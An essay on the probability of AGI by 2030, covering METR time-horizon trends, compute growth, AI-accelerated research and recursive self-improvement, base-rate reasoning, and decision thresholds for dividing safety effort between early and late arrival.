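The event they forecast is also much harder to achieve than AGI as most people define it, because the AI must be cheap, widely deployed and able to do physical work. Only the first two steps are clearly about whether AI can match people at cognitive work, and together they have a 24 per cent chance by 2043. At a constant yearly rate, that implies roughly a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030. So the 0.4 per cent estimate gives little support to someone who says 1 per cent for cognitive AGI.

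### A trend without a finishing line

The simplest case for a high probability is that AI has been improving quickly and nobody has shown why it should stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

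If the trend continued from a 40-hour week, the horizon would reach a working year in the summer of 2028 and more than 200 working years by the end of 2030. If the doubling time rose to seven months, the horizon would still reach about two and a half working years by then. In his own version of the argument, Demski compared successive models to schoolchildren, undergraduates and graduate students. The next models on that path would surpass the best people in every field, and it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at the human level.

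Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this limits what models can learn by imitation, but argued that developers had already raised the limit twice. They trained models on human ratings of their answers, which moved the limit from what people can write to what people can recognise as good. Since 2024 they have also let models attempt problems with checkable answers and trained them on the reasoning that succeeded. The limit is then what developers can test, which includes performance well above the human level.

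To get from this trend to a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs to know how long a horizon would be enough. Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* used METR's data to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder. One thought this required a horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought ten years. The longer horizon is 80 times the shorter one, or more than six doublings away. Requiring it delays the forecast by almost two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by more than three and a half years if it doubles every seven months.

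The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. In one version of the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon and whatever the target. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median of 2035, so much of the conclusion came from the shape of the curve. The forecasters had argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks takes fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week, and they later revised the model.

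Benson-Tilsen compares this kind of extrapolation to noticing that the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, and predicting a carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but engineers had to invent several new technologies first. A smooth trend in what AI can do may likewise depend on new ideas, and the trend doesn't show that those ideas will keep arriving on time.

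### Test tasks and real work

METR is also finding it harder to measure the newest models. Its older collection of tasks had too few long ones to do so reliably. The new collection adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the view that developers' methods work best where a computer can check the answer.

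OpenAI has published figures for real research work inside the company. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that AI agents complete 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run the models.

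These figures put the 50 per cent horizon for real work at OpenAI at around two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tests. That gap is about four doublings, or 14 months at METR's rate. A constant 14-month lag would hardly affect a forecast about 2030, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would affect it a great deal. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because their designers need tasks they can score mechanically.

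OpenAI's figures don't establish exactly how fast agents are improving at real work. Agents now succeed more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March at tasks half as long, so the length they can handle at a given success rate has more than doubled. The figures are consistent with the rough quadrupling that METR's trend would imply, but don't confirm it. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder ones, the success rates understate the progress.

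### Why 2030 matters

Computing power for training AI is growing quickly but can't keep doing so for long, which is a reason to expect AGI before 2030 in particular. Demski relied on an estimate that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year. One estimate from 2025 put the cost of a leading training run in 2028 at around $10 billion. The next tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. Electricity also limits growth, because AI chips were on course to use about 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028 and a further tenfold increase would take about 40 per cent.

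Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much computing power AGI needs, and gives each further tenfold increase a 15 per cent chance of being enough. If computing power grows 3.55 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 22 months. There would be three between the middle of 2025 and the end of 2030, so she would give AGI about a 39 per cent chance of arriving in that period. If growth then fell to 35 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which the best chips have improved, the next tenfold increase would take almost eight years. Provided AGI had not already come, its chance of arriving in a given year would fall from 8.5 per cent to about 2 per cent, and its chance of arriving in the five and a half years after 2030 would be only 11 per cent.

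The probability of AGI before 2030 is so high because growth is rapid in those years. The later slowdown only lowers the hazard rate after 2030, so it is not evidence that AGI will arrive by then.

The researcher Carl Shulman has made a similar argument. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen replies that it works only if developers are scaling up every input that AGI needs. If AGI also needs deep insights about intelligence, the number of people who might have them matters too, and that number is growing much more slowly. Many new researchers are varying and applying the same existing ideas. On this view, 15 per cent for each tenfold increase is far too high.

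Demski didn't think computing power would be enough either. If the only change by July 2030 were a 568-fold increase in the size of training runs, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10 per cent chance. Most of his original 60 per cent therefore depended on new methods and on AI that helps find them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, where it worked from August to October 2026, and it published its findings in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about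 that figure. At twice the earlier pace, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring about as much progress as eight years did before.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He says a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops better AI, within a year. Many people who follow the subject had expected much less. METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's reports on its models had also estimated less, at least 1.5 times in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one on Haiku 5.5.

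The doubling deserves caution, partly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR gave very little weight to the informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said AI let them work up to 12 times faster.

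An acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. Let a be the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. In most industries a is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. AI adds a second loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by c per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by b per cent, progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power when

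a + bc > 1.

For a rough estimate, they use an index that combines many tests of AI into a single score. For AI to drive a self-sustaining acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been around 9 per cent, but it seems to be rising. On this estimate, AI was not yet driving such an acceleration in September 2026.

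AGI by 2030 doesn't require AI progress to feed on itself, because computing power is still growing quickly. The threshold at which progress begins to feed on itself matters more when that growth slows. If AI has crossed it by then, the hazard rate need not fall after 2030, but if it hasn't, progress will probably slow. The pace of progress alone doesn't show whether AI has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that it can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

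Benson-Tilsen has a more basic objection. In 2025 he agreed that AI could speed up research, but doubted that it would more than roughly double the speed of research leading to AGI. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that AGI requires, and that extra free time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas. Working three times as fast also wouldn't help OpenAI if it is working on the wrong thing.

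OpenAI's staff gave him some support in November 2026, when they said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. But some specialists in the first stage of training had developed solutions with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. One of them also believed he was still better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

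Demski thinks AI could help enough without having any great ideas. In some areas of AI research, he says, a professor's vision can take 30 years and several generations of graduate students to implement. If AI made implementation quick, people could soon combine every good idea that others had already published. He gave a 30 per cent chance that this would lead to strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. This argument depends on whether the ideas already exist in scattered form, which we can't tell from METR's or OpenAI's figures.

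### Which claims from 2025 have been overtaken?

Several weaknesses that both men assumed AI had in 2025 have since shrunk or disappeared. Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to spot. Since then, AI has solved nearly all of FrontierMath. Even if OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium Prize Problem turns out to be wrong, it is no longer reasonable to say that AI can't do mathematics beyond textbook examples.

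Benson-Tilsen's explanation for the earlier progress has also proved a poor guide to what came next. Demski had compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water was rising because another dam upstream had opened, meaning that models were absorbing human data. He said that dam was now fully open, so nobody should extend the trend, though he allowed that there might be other dams. Progress on tests has since continued, and at Anthropic it seems to have accelerated, so there has been at least one other source of progress.

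His actual predictions have held up better. He listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those people come up with;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data, a figure he later thought should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

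Solving a famous problem is a different achievement from inventing concepts that other mathematicians want to use. The second prediction depends on how much human direction "on their own" permits. The researchers who credit people with the main ideas behind OpenAI's models are describing AI that still needs a good deal of direction. None of the evidence from late 2026 tests the third prediction. Demski had pointed to a competition in which small models matched GPT-2, a model from 2019, after training on about as much text as a person learns from. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed how much worse the models were, and Demski replied that the competitors had tiny budgets.

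On METR's tests, the best models have also met Wyeth's condition, which was success on realistic software tasks longer than 8 to 16 hours. But on OpenAI's real tasks, they fail about two-thirds of the time even at half that length. Whether he should now change his mind depends on what he meant by "realistic".

### Who has to prove what?

Each side in the dialogue asked the other to justify its confidence. Benson-Tilsen thinks the burden is on anyone who expects AGI soon, because a bridge stands only if someone knows how to build it, and the lack of an obstacle isn't enough. Kokotajlo answered that some things do succeed unless something stops them. For example, farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen replied that farmers were choosing among animals that evolution had already made highly capable, whereas AI developers started with nothing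 comparable.

Demski asked in turn why Benson-Tilsen was so sure that progress towards AGI was entirely different from the AI progress everybody could see. This is a fair question for someone at 1 per cent. The claim that AGI is possible by 2030 needs little support, but 1 per cent means odds of 99 to 1 against, and odds that extreme need good reasons in either direction. Someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing has reason to doubt both that there are none and that there are many.

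How much evidence it takes to justify each number depends on a person's starting probability, and even an uninformed person has to choose a way of counting to get one. The rule of thumb that earlier gave an infinite mean wait illustrates this. If people have been trying for T years without success, the rule gives a chance of t/(T + t) that they succeed within the next t years. The table applies it from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2030. The last row counts research effort instead of years and assumes that total effort doubles every two years.

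| What the forecaster counts from | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Evidence needed to reach 60% | Evidence needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 7% | 4.2 bits for | 3.0 bits against |
| The rise of deep learning, 2012 | 30% | 1.8 bits for | 5.4 bits against |
| The first GPT model, 2018 | 44% | 0.9 bits for | 6.3 bits against |
| Total research effort | 85% | 1.9 bits against | 9.1 bits against |

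The same rule gives anything from 7 to 85 per cent. The higher figures deserve some suspicion, because the rule always gives a high probability to a young project. In 1958, two years after Dartmouth, it would have given a 73 per cent chance of AGI within five and a half years. Counting from 2012 or 2018 also assumes that deep learning or GPT was the beginning of the right attempt, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The last row assumes that every paper brings AGI closer, but Benson-Tilsen thinks most don't.

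None of these starting points is close to 1 per cent. A forecaster could get there by choosing a different comparison class, such as ambitious goals that scientists did not yet know how to reach, but she would have to show that only about 1 per cent of them are reached within five years. Saying that her probability is "smeared out" over time would not justify the figure, because the phrase fits many different distributions. If she spread her probability evenly over the next 100 years, she would give 5.5 per cent to the period up to the end of 2030. If she spread it over 200 years, she would still give that period almost 3 per cent.

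In late November 2026, with about four years left, counting from Dartmouth gives a probability of 5.5 per cent. To raise that to 60 per cent, a person must think that everything she has learned about AI is about 26 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 than if it isn't. Even if she thinks the evidence would be certain to appear if AGI were coming by 2030, she can give it only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing otherwise. That is hard to defend while AI can do a week's work on a test but fails most half-day tasks inside OpenAI. We would see much the same results if AI excelled at whatever developers can check and remained weak elsewhere. She could justify a high number more easily if she had good reason to count from 2012 instead.

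To go from 5.5 per cent down to 1, she would have to think the same evidence almost six times as likely if AGI is not coming by 2030 as if it is. The missing update can't justify that, because it can make AI's successes nearly worthless as evidence for AGI but can't turn them into evidence against it. AI's failures at judgement could count against it, but they would have to outweigh the successes by a wide margin. Anyone still at 1 per cent in late 2026 therefore relies mostly on having started very low, and needs an argument for starting there.

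## At what probabilities do plans change?

People who disagree about the chance of AGI by 2030 may still agree about what to do, because a decision often depends only on whether the probability is above or below some threshold.

Suppose a precaution costs C, and saves B if AGI comes by 2030 but nothing otherwise. At a probability of p, the expected saving is pB, so the precaution is worth taking when

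p > C/B.

If a precaution costs 1 and saves 8 if AGI arrives by 2030, the threshold for taking it is a probability of 12.5 per cent. Somebody at 10 per cent expects to save 0.8 and shouldn't take it, while somebody at 30 per cent expects to save 2.4 and should. Demski had no reason to change his mind about a precaution like this when he halved his credence from 60 to 30 per cent, because he stayed above the threshold, but somebody who moved from 10 to 15 per cent would have crossed it.

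Weather forecasters have used this rule for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to 1922 and gives the example of ice on a road. In one case, preparing for overnight snow cost $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime, and being caught unprepared would have cost about $1 million. A 0.4 per cent chance of snow was enough to justify the overtime.

The threshold depends on the precaution, so no single probability of AGI by 2030 can be the cutoff for every decision.

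| Saving for each unit of cost | Threshold | Who should pay, out of people at 1, 10, 30 and 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | All of them |
| 8 | 12.5% | Those at 30 and 60 |
| 2 | 50% | Only the one at 60 |
| 1.25 | 80% | None of them |

A government's contingency plan might belong in the first row. If it costs £10 million to write and would save £10 billion, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and even Benson-Tilsen's 1 per cent is ten times that. But governments often write plans and then fail to use them. If this plan has only a one-in-twenty chance of producing that saving, the threshold rises to 2 per cent, and someone whose probability is 1 per cent should spend the money elsewhere.

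Toby Ord warns ministers against choosing whichever credible date for AGI suits them. He says this would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carrying on as normal because the experts also think it might not erupt. He also thinks governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it will probably last until AGI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible.

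A public warning needs a higher probability than a quiet precaution, because people who have heard false alarms are less likely to act on the next one. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the weather forecasters' model and found that it raised the best threshold for a warning above C/B. Ord expects something similar with *AI 2027*. Many people heard the scenario reported as a firm prediction, and they may dismiss its authors if 2027 passes quietly. A government could therefore be right to prepare for AGI at a probability too low to justify telling the public to prepare.

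Some choices do harm if AGI comes late. Suppose someone considers emptying her pension to pay for two years of urgent work. She would gain G if AGI comes early and lose L if it comes late, so she should do it only if p, the probability that it comes early, is above L/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent, and at 60 per cent she expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the amount at stake.

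She might do better to wait, though. Suppose another year of evidence will move her credence to either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. At 80 per cent she would go ahead and expect to gain 0.6, and at 40 per cent she would keep her pension. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 0.3, which is better than the 0.2 she expects from acting now unless the delay reduces her gain by more than 0.1. Demski went from 60 to 30 per cent after a few weeks of argument, so he would have been unwise to make an irreversible gamble on his first number, even though it was above the threshold.

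### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Funders and research fields also have to decide how to divide their effort between "early" AGI, which arrives by the end of 2030, and "late" AGI, which arrives after that. The best division depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. The assumption is reasonable when nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researchers or ten thousand. Under it, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the amount of work already being done.

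The division also depends on leverage, which is how much good a unit of work does in one scenario compared with another. Suppose early arrival has a leverage of 3. At equal levels of effort, another unit of work aimed at early arrival then does three times as much good if AGI comes early as another unit aimed at late arrival does if AGI comes late. If x is now the share of effort that goes to early arrival, the next unit of early work has an expected value of 3p/x, and the next unit of late work has an expected value of (1 − p)/(1 − x). If one were higher, it would pay to move effort towards it, so in the best division they are equal:

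x = 3p/(3p + 1 − p).

The table gives this share, along with the shares for equal leverage and for a leverage of 3 in favour of late arrival.

| Credence in AGI by 2030 | Early share if early leverage is 3 | Early share if leverage is equal | Early share if late leverage is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 43% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
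| 60% | 82% | 60% | 33% |

If work has equal leverage whether AGI arrives early or late, the share of effort that should go to early arrival equals its probability. If work has three times the leverage when AGI arrives early, half the effort should go to early arrival at a probability of 25 per cent. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 30 per cent can therefore think it unlikely and still put most of her work into preparing for it.

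Leverage multiplies the odds just as evidence does, so a leverage of 3 has the same effect on the division of effort as 1.6 bits of evidence for early arrival. Benson-Tilsen and Demski began 7.2 bits apart, so Benson-Tilsen would need to believe the leverage was about 150 to divide effort as Demski would have with equal leverage.

With a leverage of 3, the early share changes fastest at low probabilities. Raising the probability from 1 to 10 per cent adds 22 percentage points to the early share, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent adds only 7.

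Cotton-Barratt warns that his models' results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of work rises with the square root of effort instead, returns diminish more slowly and the best division of effort is more lopsided. With a leverage of 3, the early share is about 0.1 per cent at a credence of 1 per cent, and 95 per cent at a credence of 60 per cent. If returns didn't diminish at all, then at the same leverage everyone with a credence above 25 per cent should work only on early arrival, and everyone below it only on late arrival.

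### Books, degrees and new fields

Ord applied this kind of reasoning to whether he should write another book. A book takes about five years to write, publish and reach enough readers to have much effect. He used to think there wasn't enough time left. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. Writing one is still the better choice if it would be more than 1.25 times as good as his best quick project.

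That calculation assumes the quick project would do the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. If it would do three times as much good if AI arrives early, its expected value is multiplied by 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The book's expected value is multiplied by 1 − p, so the book has to be (1 + 2p)/(1 − p) times as good to match it.

| Chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off | How many times as good it must be, with equal leverage | How many times as good, if early leverage is 3 |
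|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Ord accepts that early work may deserve a bonus of this sort, and that the bonus can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

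A degree can be a closer call. The newsletter Multiplier gives the example of someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's that makes her 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036. If she plans around a median of late 2033 for transformative AI, the two options tie, because five years at 1.4 times her usual effectiveness equal seven ordinary years.

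The newsletter then replaces the median with probabilities for when the most important decisions about AI will be made. Ryan Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15 per cent before 2029, 45 per cent from 2029 to 2036 and 40 per cent later. If the student takes the degree, she gives up the first 15 points and gains 40 per cent of the next 45, which is 18, so she should take it. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage, she gives up the equivalent of 45 points to gain 18, so she should take the job.

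The degree is only slightly better, and any early leverage above 1.2 would make it the worse choice. The case for it would be stronger if the master's student kept working while she studied. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced models, ran a student group during her own doctorate. She points out that doctoral students often have flexible hours, some authority and a campus full of people to organise. If the master's student could do half her normal work while studying, the break-even leverage would double to 2.4.

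Founding a field takes longer but can achieve far more, because a field can keep growing. Ord recalls that about ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was then trying to start. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined since 2009. Both examples are successes, and plenty of new fields and organisations come to nothing.

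We can use growth rates to estimate when the wait is worthwhile. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At 25 per cent a year, a field would grow to 9.3 times its original size in ten years. With an early leverage of 3, starting the field would then beat direct work now if the chance of AGI within those ten years was below about 73 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, the field would grow to only 2.6 times its original size, and that threshold would fall to about 35 per cent.

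The answer for somebody who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2030 therefore depends on what she expects afterwards. If the yearly chance she assigns stays the same after 2030, her total probability passes 80 per cent by the end of 2035, and she shouldn't start even the fast-growing field. If the yearly chance drops to 3 per cent, the total reaches only 66 per cent by then, and she should start that field.

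Plans for late arrival also have to suit a different world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, Americans will have voted in two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may have collapsed. Ord advises people planning for that world to be more open to ideas that would fail in today's politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please today's company and government leaders. He also suggests spending less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

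### Who has more leverage?

A leverage of 3 is only an assumption, and people disagree about whether preparing for early arrival has any advantage. Greenblatt thinks it does and that most people should focus on it. He argues that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work will matter more. They will also have a better idea of which companies and methods to prepare for. He considers early arrival more dangerous too, which leaves more harm to prevent.

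Multiplier uses these reasons to support its own figures, which put leverage before 2029 at three times that of the years 2029 to 2036, and leverage after 2036 at a third. It admits the figures could be completely wrong, because they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for similar estimates, with "soon" meaning within 20 years. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as in the following 50 years, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that late arrival would eventually receive ten times as much work as early arrival. These multiply to 3.3, so direct work on early arrival would be about three times as valuable at the margin as direct work on late arrival. But the lowest answers to each question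 multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153. In a second model, where work done now attracts more people later, work on late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

Most of the early advantage in the first model comes from the work that other people will do later, which is also why some kinds of work are better done now and others later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord discusses nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will require. That favours leaving detailed technical work until the problem is closer, and using the early years to choose a direction and recruit people. Cotton-Barratt replies that if the deadline might come early, we should do some of the technical work now because nobody will have a second chance to do it.

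Greenblatt's point about danger also depends on whether anyone can reduce that danger. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen claims that if AGI comes in five years, everyone will die, because researchers won't have learned to make it safe by then. Somebody who accepts this should expect safety research aimed at early AGI to have almost no leverage, even if she is sure that AGI is coming early. Greenblatt also considers early arrival especially dangerous, but thinks people can still reduce the danger and so draws the opposite conclusion.

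Benson-Tilsen would put more effort into slow projects such as increasing human intelligence, so that cleverer people could work on the problem later. He also thinks funders neglect such projects even when the funders' probabilities are right. Each funder pays for only the few projects at the top of its list, and the lists are similar, so everyone funds fast projects. At a credence of 50 per cent and an early leverage of 3, for example, a quarter of all effort should go to projects suited to late arrival, but none does if every funder backs only its first choice. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to get funding.

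Leverage also varies with the kind of work. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it protects would be good. Early arrival makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power, and two Forethought researchers estimated that a future without a takeover would be about 30 to 50 per cent better with arrival in 2035 than in 2027. If both dates were equally likely, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50 per cent more than in 2035.

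Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Forethought therefore advises them to focus on dates nearer 2035. It advises people trying to improve the future in other ways to focus on even later dates, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought considers more likely if AGI arrives late. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his own position. The estimates are very rough, and Forethought says its researchers could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

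### Work that helps in both cases

Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less likely to help if AGI comes early. If half of all early work carries over to late arrival, but no late work carries over to early arrival, the formula's early share doubles, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, because late arrival already benefits from some of the early work. With a leverage of 3, the early share rises from 43 to 86 per cent at a credence of 20 per cent, and reaches 100 per cent at a credence of 50 per cent.

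*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research can carry over too, because even a badly incomplete research programme gives future AI researchers something to continue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If half of late work carried over and no early work did, the late share of effort would double instead, so at a credence of 20 per cent all effort should go to late arrival. The direction of transfer can therefore matter more than whether the right credence is 20 or 50 per cent. That direction probably differs between projects, since an AI could take over an unfinished proof but not a network of officials who trust one another.

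Another argument for working on early arrival first is that if AGI comes late, people can do the work that late arrival calls for afterwards. This is convincing for work that can wait, but it fails for movements, careers and research fields, which need the intervening years to grow.

Greenblatt and Ord may also disagree about what people are already doing. Greenblatt gives a 50 per cent chance within five years and Ord gives 20, though for somewhat different events. With a leverage of 3, the share of effort spent on early arrival should be 75 per cent for Greenblatt and 43 per cent for Ord. If the actual share is below 43 per cent, both should want more early work, and if it is above 75 per cent, both should want more late work. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on early arrival and underrate projects that take five years or more, although he would like governments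 and academics to do more about early arrival. He admits that the overall division of effort is hard to know. Multiplier leaves open whether the current division is far wrong. An estimate of the actual share could settle part of this dispute without anyone changing their forecast.

### How much does a more precise date help?

Greenblatt writes about timelines but thinks people can fixate too much on their details. He says a median timeline of 15 years instead of 6 doesn't make a big difference to what people should do, but that going from a 20 to a 50 per cent estimated chance of fully automated AI research within three years should change strategy substantially.

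The leader of PauseAI US goes further and thinks most timeline updates have no bearing on good decisions. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They seemed to think work unfinished by their median date would count for nothing. She recommends choosing something that helps no matter when AGI comes, such as campaigning for a pause. If a plan does the same good in every scenario, its value doesn't depend on p.

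We can use the division-of-effort formula to test how much a more precise probability helps. With logarithmic returns, dividing effort badly does as much harm as losing some fraction of all the effort. The table assumes an early leverage of 3.

| Credence the evidence supports | Credence people act on | Equivalent loss of total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 19% |
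| 1% | 60% | 78% |
| 60% | 1% | 91% |

Small corrections to a forecast matter very little. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, moving the median from 12 years away to 10 raises the chance of AGI in the next four years from 21 to 24 per cent. Failing to notice that change wastes about half a per cent of total effort, which is too little to justify abandoning a good project. But the difference between Benson-Tilsen's number and Demski's original one is far too large to ignore.

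Greenblatt's two examples are harder to separate than he suggests. At a constant yearly rate, a median of 15 years implies a 13 per cent chance within three years, and a median of 6 implies 29 per cent. If "early" means within those three years, the early share rises substantially, from 31 to 55 per cent. He is right only if the two forecasters agree about the next few years and disagree mainly about what comes later. That can happen with skewed curves, but we can't tell from their medians alone whether it has.

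Models of how fast to spend money show a similar pattern. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated the best spending rates for funders who want AGI to go well. On their middle assumption about how hard the problem is, funders should spend about 30 per cent of their capital a year this decade if their median date for AGI is 2030, 12 per cent if it is 2040 and 10 per cent if it is 2050. Confusing 2040 with 2050 would therefore hardly matter, but funders who planned for 2040 when they should have planned for 2030 would have much of their money unspent when it was needed.

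Other assumptions can matter more than the date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model and finds that the best rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even with an aggressive timeline. A funder who expects AGI soon would therefore learn more by working out why the two models differ than by moving her median by a year.

Leverage may deserve more attention for the same reason. Suppose 20 per cent is the right credence, but people assign a leverage of 3 to early arrival when it belongs to late arrival. They will give early arrival 43 per cent of their effort when it should get 8 per cent, which is equivalent to losing 27 per cent of everything they do. They lost only 19 per cent by acting on a credence of 20 per cent when the right one was 50.

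## When is a credence strategically poor?

In the comments below the dialogue, Demski asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen what probability of AGI by 2030 he would bother to argue against. Benson-Tilsen replied that he disagrees with someone who says 10 per cent, but that the number alone gives them little to discuss. At about 25 per cent, he starts to expect that they could find the disagreement by asking why their numbers differ so much. He also starts to feel that the other person has "strategically bad probabilities", meaning beliefs he thinks are false and that lead to actions he thinks are mistaken.

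He then had second thoughts about 10 per cent. He wrote that if it implies something like 20 per cent by 2035, it probably has bad strategic implications too. His opening remarks in the dialogue help explain why 2035 matters to him. He thinks people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as bad) put too much of their effort into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years of the dialogue, which means before the middle of 2035. In a later comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he called the field's mix of projects "out-of-whack".

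Benson-Tilsen said that 25 per cent wasn't a sharp cutoff and saw no reason why there should be one. His cutoffs also depend on his own credence of 0.5 to 1 per cent, and somebody whose credence was 20 per cent would not object to 25. Demski's credence stayed above 25 per cent even after he halved it, so it was still strategically bad in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

Other people could use the same phrase for different complaints about a forecast:

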